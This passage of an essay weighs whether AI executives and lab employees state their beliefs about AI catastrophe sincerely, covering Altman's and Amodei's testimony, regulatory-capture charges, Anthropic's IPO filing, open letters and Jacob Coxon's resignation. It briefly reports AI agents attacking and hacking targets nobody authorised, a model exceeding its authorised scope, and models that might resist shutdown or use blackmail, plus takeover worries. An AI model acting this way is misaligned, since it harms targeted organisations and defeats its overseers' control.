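On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his opening statement, he said the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks" and suggested that the government might license AI models above a threshold of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal later read him the sentence from his 2015 post and said Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. The post doesn't mention jobs, but Altman didn't correct him and said he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be", according to CNN (2023).

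Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2023) called this answer vague. Altman added that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*, 2023). KRDO reports that he also listed disinformation and voter manipulation among his greatest concerns. Two weeks later, he signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

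So within one month he avoided the word "extinction" in front of senators, even when one of them quoted his own warning, and then signed a statement that used it. This is close to the comparison that a test for shading needs, but it involved no figure, so it counts as misleading emphasis at most. He may have been following the senator's lead. Signing a statement that made headlines around the world would also be an odd way to hide a belief.

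His tone then became more reassuring. In an interview that November he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and the only downside he specified in a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, was disruption to the labour market. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though he had proposed licences himself two years earlier. But at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he told an audience of bankers that he worried about losing control of AI, and about AI systems taking over by accident.

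In September 2026 Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The day before Amodei published his essay, Bloomberg had reported that Altman told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). Here his internal and public messages were much the same, although the head of a company that size must expect his remarks to staff to leak.

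### Amodei's figures

Amodei has given numerical estimates of the risk, but not to Congress. On 10 July 2023 he warned a business conference that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Later that month he testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. His written testimony divided the risks into short, medium and long term. It focused on the medium term, above all the chance that AI would help people carry out large biological attacks within two or three years. It placed existential risk at the extreme end of the long-term problems and gave no probability for it.

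That October, on a podcast hosted by the venture capitalist Logan Bartlett, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Many pages repeated the range, including CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*. He was counting misuse by people and governments as well as AI acting on its own, so his estimate for a takeover alone would presumably be lower.

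The Senate therefore heard about the danger but not how likely Amodei thought it was. A probability of up to one in four would have interested the senators, and he must have had some idea of it by July. Still, he used the word "existential" under his own name in a document for lawmakers, while Altman did not use it in his spoken opening statement.

In September 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go really well, though he said of p(doom), "I really hate that term" (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)). The 25% figure is the top of the range he gave in 2023, so it doesn't show that he had become more worried. "Really badly" is vague enough to include disasters that most people would survive.

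Amodei sounded more alarmed in his 2026 essays than his figures would suggest. In January he criticised "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models, mainly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when he was giving a p(doom) of 10–25%. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, he wrote, so nobody would have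 known what to do with the extra time.

Like Altman and Hassabis, Sundar Pichai of Google avoids numbers. He told Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, though he thought the underlying risk was pretty high. Elon Musk does give numbers, but after releasing a new model in July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

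### The charge that fear sells

People who distrust these warnings suspect that companies benefit from them. A warning makes a product sound powerful to customers and investors, and it may attract staff who want to be part of something momentous. It may also persuade governments to pass rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a small rival can't, which economists call regulatory capture.

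Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, made the charge of regulatory capture in the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023. He said some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He also said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for damaging laws. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of much the same. Hinton replied that his own departure from Google didn't fit the theory.

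In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge against Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published a speech that month in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said that people were right to be afraid of it. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei published a reply pointing out that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

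Sacks produced no internal document or private remark showing that Clark was less afraid than he claimed. His argument was about who benefits, and it also applies to him and Ng, who both invest in companies that new rules might burden. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown, has also questioned Amodei's motives. On a podcast in July 2025, Amodei called it an outrageous lie that he wanted to control the industry because he trusted nobody else to build AI safely (Fortune (2025)).

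The call to slow down revived the charge. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. It also recalled that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam, and said that GPT-2 now looks primitive. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video start-up, complained that regulation aimed at the leading laboratories would let them write the rules and keep competitors out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* noted that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering.

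### The case that calm sells better

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the publicity theory by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He reasoned that if alarm helped the industry, these leaders would be the ones warning the loudest. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity.

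The others were mostly dismissive. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation and didn't answer the question. Some executives below CEO level were exceptions, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

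The best evidence of a motive in Lovely's collection is a 2014 dinner described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Metz reports that Zuckerberg invited Musk to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm by moving into AI. This was a private attempt to reduce alarm for a commercial reason. Critics of Altman and Amodei haven't found a similar private attempt to raise alarm for a commercial reason. Lovely also quotes an employee at a leading AI company who had privately discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the founders' concern was usually genuine. The employee is anonymous and an insider, so the quotation is weaker evidence.

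Lovely's collection is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot to spread fear, but it doesn't rule out one among the specialised laboratories. Apple and Amazon were rich before anyone worried about chatbots, and fear could only drive their customers away. In 2015 OpenAI had no product and needed to recruit scientists whom Google could pay more, so alarm might have helped OpenAI even while it harmed Apple. The calm executives may also mean what they say, in which case we can't infer anything about incentives from their statements.

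### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about when, where and how a leader will warn:

| | If alarm helps the speaker's business | If calm helps it, and warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Before there is a product | Little alarm | Frank alarm, which fades as the company grows |
| To investors | As much alarm as to the public, or more | Less alarm than to the public |
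| On regulation | Support for rules that hurt rivals more | Support even for rules that hurt the speaker |
| When acting on the warning is costly | Talk but no delay | Some delay |

Altman's record fits the right-hand column on the first test. His statements were most alarming in 2015 and grew milder after 2023, as OpenAI acquired customers and investors. But he had been warning about AI for only a short time before he had something to gain. In May 2015, three months after his blog post, he emailed Musk to suggest that if somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When he joked about great companies that June, he was already thinking of starting one. Amodei also worked on AI safety before he had a company to promote, and in 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents with AI systems. That paper deliberately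 avoided extreme scenarios, so it is more a sign of interest in safety than a warning of catastrophe.

### What Anthropic told investors

The second test became possible in 2026. Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement to the American securities regulator on 1 June (Anthropic (2026)), made it public in October and listed its shares on 19 November. The filing states that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warns that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

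A company that sells shares has to disclose what could hurt their value, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so Anthropic would include this warning whether or not it was sincere. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that sprawling lists of risks are common. The length of the risk section is a little more informative. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company and listed in June, gave about 38 of 277 pages to risks, half the proportion that Anthropic did (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). Some of that difference is to be expected, since SpaceX mostly sells launches and satellite internet.

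The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the whole filing and thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, as if Anthropic wanted a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. In his September essay, Amodei gave that same process as his first reason for slowing down.

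Amodei led with hope when the law left him free to choose his emphasis. In Anthropic's video for prospective investors, he said that "we can create an age of miracles" and added that the company had to manage the risks carefully (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). On the day of the listing, he spoke of "very real risks" (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026) and promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe, whatever the business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He does not repeat the 25% figure to the people buying shares in any of these reports.

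This pattern supports the view that investors prefer a calm message, though less clearly than it seems. Amodei's public essays also open with cures for disease, so the difference is only one of proportion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Investors weren't frightened off, but the price doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company with a more cheerful founder. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some investors would value the stock lower because Anthropic's legal form obliges it to weigh the good of humanity against profit.

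The appeal of caution to customers and job candidates makes it even harder to test whether leaders' warnings are sincere. Amodei has told Fortune that businesses want models they can understand and control, so a reputation for caution brings in revenue (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If so, his warnings help the company even if he believes them. A company that sells safety would be expected to talk about danger whether its motive was sincere concern or commercial interest.

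### Rules that bind the speaker

If the regulatory-capture charge is right, AI companies should ask for rules that burden small competitors more heavily. Altman's 2023 proposal for licences could be read that way, although it covered only models above a capability threshold. His later conduct is harder to reconcile with the charge, because someone who had stirred up fear to get regulation would be unlikely to oppose it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California safety bill, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have spared nearly every start-up. By 2025 Altman opposed compulsory approval altogether.

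Anthropic has asked for more regulation. It sought changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and called for a national standard that would make developers disclose how they test for dangers (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Anthropic already published this information, so the rule would have required little extra work. A year later, alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company proposed compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The proposed rules would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's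 new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

These thresholds answer the simplest form of the charge, because a small start-up would be exempt and Anthropic wouldn't. They don't answer the subtler charge that the rules would burden potential rivals more than Anthropic. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but about 0.06% for Anthropic, which took in $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Relative to revenue, the burden is 70 times heavier for the company that is just big enough to become a serious rival. Someone who feared catastrophe would draw the line around the largest developers because their models are the most dangerous, but someone who feared competition might draw it in the same place, so the proposal is equally good evidence of either motive.

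The power to block a model could harm Anthropic far more than paperwork would, so a company that wanted only to hamper its rivals would be taking a large risk by asking for it.

### When a warning costs money

A company gives up more by delaying a product than by issuing a warning, so the pauses of 2026 are the most informative part of the record. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

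OpenAI has also held back its own work out of caution. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents on another company, so they may reflect fear of lawsuits and regulators more than fear of extinction. Either company would have reason to keep a misbehaving product off the market even if its leaders had a low p(doom).

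Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 50% estimate that a company's warnings are sincere. If sincere companies would accept a six-week delay 60% of the time and insincere ones 20% of the time, seeing the company accept the delay should raise the estimate to 75%. If both kinds of company would mention existential risk in a prospectus 95% of the time, seeing it there should leave the estimate at 50%.

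The 20% shouldn't be much lower, because holding back a product can also be good publicity. OpenAI drew a lot of attention in 2019 by withholding GPT-2, and calling a model too dangerous to sell can make people want it more. Anthropic's conduct also leaves room for suspicion. It announced its delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion, when it could easily afford one. It waits only 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors, while asking Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Hindustan Times reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work.

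Each of these facts also has an innocent explanation. A company that waits 90 days alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is why Amodei wants a law. He opposes a complete halt and believes that careful builders can make the risks very small, so if he were sincere, one would expect him to favor a short delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He hasn't said what probability of catastrophe would change his mind.

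Private records could distinguish belief from salesmanship better than any of this, as Altman's 2015 email shows. More records may come out in court. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such a suit makes executives' internal estimates valuable as evidence, which also gives executives a new reason not to record them.

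## Laboratory employees, contracts and open letters

People who work at AI companies hear what their managers say about the risk of AI catastrophe when no customers or investors are listening. They could tell outsiders whether what the managers say in public is milder, but they have their own reasons to keep quiet.

### What keeps employees silent

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so by his own account nobody had silenced him. But a famous employee who calls AI a threat to humanity makes news about his employer, and he may hold back out of loyalty alone. Hinton was still at Google that March when he declined to give CBS a number, and he gave all the figures he is known for after he left. However, he was also becoming much more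 worried about AI that spring, so the timing doesn't show that loyalty had kept him from giving a figure.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign contracts promising never to criticise it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Sam Altman that people who broke this promise would lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and within days the company began releasing former employees from the clauses. Such a clause can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it, because there is nothing to enforce against someone who complies.

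Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement restricting criticism of the company. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. In June he told the New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying humanity or doing it catastrophic harm. The agreement did not cover estimates of risk, but it is hard to say that AI will probably ruin humanity without criticising a company that builds it. Still, his high estimate after leaving suggests that the job had affected what he said publicly only if he gave a lower figure, or refused to give one, while he worked there.

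### Thirteen signatures in 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They said whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and governments hadn't yet regulated many of the risks. The signatories asked companies to drop bans on criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

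| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

All six anonymous signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company who signed by name. Fear of an employer could explain this pattern, but 13 signatories are too few to show how common that fear was. The two anonymous former employees no longer had jobs at OpenAI to lose, and the company had just backed away from its exit clauses. They may still have distrusted the company, or hoped to work elsewhere in a small industry. Daniel Ziegler, one of the letter's organisers, said he hadn't been afraid to speak up internally when he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021.

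OpenAI had an anonymous hotline for staff by then, according to The Decoder. Employees can use a hotline to tell managers they are worried, but this doesn't correct the public's impression. In public testimony that September, another signatory, William Saunders, told senators that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own (Saunders, 2024). He attached the letter to his testimony.

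### Waiting for others to go first

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people decide whether to join a riot, a strike or any other act that is safer when others take part. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose each of ten employees will speak only after a certain number of others have, and that this threshold is different for each employee, from 0 to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, then the one with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, only the first employee would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others.

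The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider counting speakers would find ten worried employees in one company and one in the other, even though all 20 might be equally worried. Kuran's preference falsification can therefore persist in one workplace and collapse in another that is almost identical.

A joint letter can get the stalled group to speak up. The organiser privately asks each employee to sign on condition that enough others do, then publishes all the names together. Nobody has a threshold above 9, so if all ten sign, everyone's condition is met. The letter appears with ten names, whereas only one employee would have spoken up if they had gone one at a time.

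The Center for AI Safety was responding to a similar problem when it published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short introduction, the Center wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know how many others were worried and know that the others knew it too. Hundreds of people signed, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Employees of those companies who mentioned extinction after that were repeating a concern their own leaders had publicly endorsed.

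The number of signatures doesn't measure how many people had been holding back. GPT-4 had come out eleven weeks earlier, and some signatories may have become worried only recently. Signing also didn't require any particular p(doom), since someone who puts the risk at 1% can consider it a global priority as sincerely as someone who puts it at 90%.

### A letter that management endorsed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200 a day later, including senior executives.

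The employees who signed this letter had much less to fear from their employers than the 13 people who signed in 2024, because Dario Amodei also signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Roughly 96% of employees across the three companies had not signed, but some may never have seen the letter, so the count doesn't put an upper limit on how many agreed with it.

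Management support makes signing safer, but it also gives people who aren't worried a reason to sign. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried half and 2% of the others sign a letter, 11% of the staff have signed, and about nine in ten signatories are worried. If management endorses the letter and those rates rise to 40% and 20%, 30% of the staff sign, but only two in three signatories are worried. Anthropic, the company whose chief executive signed, had the highest signing rate, but it also attracts people who already worry about AI, so management's approval may have had little effect.

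The letter contains no probabilities, and people with different views signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed the letter but opposed any halt.

In thezvi's view, this breadth was intentional. He thinks the organisers got as many important signatures as they could for a given strength of wording, partly by not spelling out the threat to humanity's existence. Nate Soares called the result "softpedaling". The letter opens with the remark that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this outcome isn't guaranteed. Soares thought this was a strange way to report that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or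 above 90%. He and thezvi differ mainly about whether the extra signatures were worth the milder wording. Readers can't tell how afraid a signatory is from a letter worded so that less fearful colleagues could sign it too.

Some later uses of the letter made it sound stronger than it was. ABC11 headlined its report *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although the letter asked only for the means to slow down. In September, Samuel Marks of Anthropic attached the letter to a post about human extinction, as The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* describes. A reader could easily assume that more than a thousand researchers had endorsed his warning, although their letter doesn't mention extinction.

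### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

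Few people with inside knowledge have so plainly accused executives of shading their views in public. But Coxon named nobody, gave no figures, and quoted no private remarks to compare with public ones. He had also worked at Anthropic for only four months.

Responses from people who still worked there make his claim more credible. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within minutes that Coxon was right and that he personally put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that The New York Times also saw a group chat in which an Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've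 all been saying". Private messages like this are rare evidence, but the employee didn't specify which of Coxon's claims everyone had been making. Coxon had posted about extinction, the race between companies and the irresponsibility of both his employers.

Dozens of people in the industry then supported Coxon in public, which seems to fit Granovetter's model. "Jacob took the group chat public," another Anthropic employee wrote, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But many employees may also have become more worried at the same time, without waiting for others. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July, staff at several laboratories had met to discuss what to do. Hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Probably some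 employees changed their minds, as Clark's post suggests, and others said publicly what they already thought, as the group chat comment suggests.

Coxon gave up money to speak candidly. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, and his warning could only have lowered its value. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly been at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares. Given his incentives, Coxon is unlikely to have exaggerated to sell a product, but he could still have misjudged the risk.

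Employees who resign are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose ten employees at a company put the risk at 60% and the other 90 put it at 10%, for an average of 15%. If five of the ten leave and give interviews, the public hears 60%, while the average among those who remain falls to 12.6%. Neither figure matches the original 15%, even though everyone is candid.

Two colleagues with the same p(doom) can make opposite decisions about resigning because they disagree about where they can do more good. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that the belief that rivals would move faster no longer justified taking part. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed.

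The beliefs of employees who say nothing are harder to establish. A researcher who had recently left one AI company told CNN that a majority of people in the community "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). That is one person's impression, and "some chance" could mean 0.1% or 50%. Bensinger's 2021 survey included too few laboratory employees to help. An anonymous poll of all staff about one defined outcome by one date would be more useful than further signatures on open letters.

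### Speaking in public or pressing from inside

Before the 2026 letter, Nanda and Soares had argued online about how safety researchers at AI companies should use their influence. Soares wanted them to mention in public, even as a friendly aside on a podcast, that they would prefer the whole world to stop. He thought listeners heard hours of cheerful technical discussion and concluded that the scientists had things under control.

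Nanda thought internal pressure would usually work better. Most safety researchers have no public profile, so their colleagues wouldn't notice what they had or hadn't said to journalists. A memo, or a frank comment in a company-wide chat, would reach the people who build the models with less risk of a scandal. He worried that public outbursts would make senior managers see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

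Nanda also explained how a large company limits what its staff say without ordering anyone to lie. Permission to give interviews depends partly on whether the company trusts an employee to avoid remarks that would produce a hostile headline, and its press office often insists on the right to edit a podcast. He said only true things in public but avoided some subjects. He accepted that viewers who assumed he was fully speaking his mind in an interview might draw wrong conclusions. He considered this a real drawback, but an ordinary part of representing an employer.

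Soares replied that alignment research is different from most corporate work because companies use it to justify continuing. If a company withdrew a researcher's permission to speak because the researcher had briefly agreed with Nobel laureates, he thought the researcher should protest and, if that failed, leave and say why. Nanda doubted that such a penalty would reveal much about the company, because press officers routinely protect its image and have little to do with the people who decide how to train a model.

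A former OpenAI researcher who had once shared Nanda's view described feeling a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. In hindsight, he often couldn't identify anything concrete to fear. He had come to think that very few people in these situations act on their own beliefs, and that almost everyone watches what others do. If he is right, employees who use their influence quietly don't make their colleagues more willing to speak publicly.

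One participant would have been shocked if even 50 employees publicly asked for everyone to stop. The July 2026 letter, with 1,134 signatures, doesn't refute this because it asked for much less. Coxon's resignation better supports Soares, since it prompted some employees to urge their executives to pause, according to The Irish Times. Public and internal pressure can therefore reinforce each other. But the July hacking incident had already alarmed many of the same people, and Nanda had predicted that internal arguments would become easier as AI became more frightening.

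### Testimony in New York

On 5 October 2026, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified at a New York City Council hearing, as did representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026).

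Coxon told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" to AI, and that this could end in extinction. An editor who recorded this as a p(doom) above 50% would misstate his view, because he was estimating the chance of losing control if nothing changes, not the chance of extinction.

Menin asked each company's representative to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could give a number for the risk.

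Anthropic's representative, Logan Graham, could have quoted his chief executive's estimate of 25% or Hubinger's of more than 10%, but those are personal estimates, and a number he gave under oath would have become the company's. Dwyer's answer may also have been sincere, since someone who finds every plausible figure intolerable has little reason to choose between them. The contrast with Coxon is therefore weak evidence that employment suppresses estimates, also because the council heard from former employees already known for their alarm, while the companies chose their own representatives.

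Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin invited other current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The council is also considering a rule that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law. That would offset some of the money an employee risks by speaking, though sceptics could then suspect the employee of speaking for the money. It wouldn't help someone whose only disclosure is that colleagues privately put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, because holding that view breaks no law.
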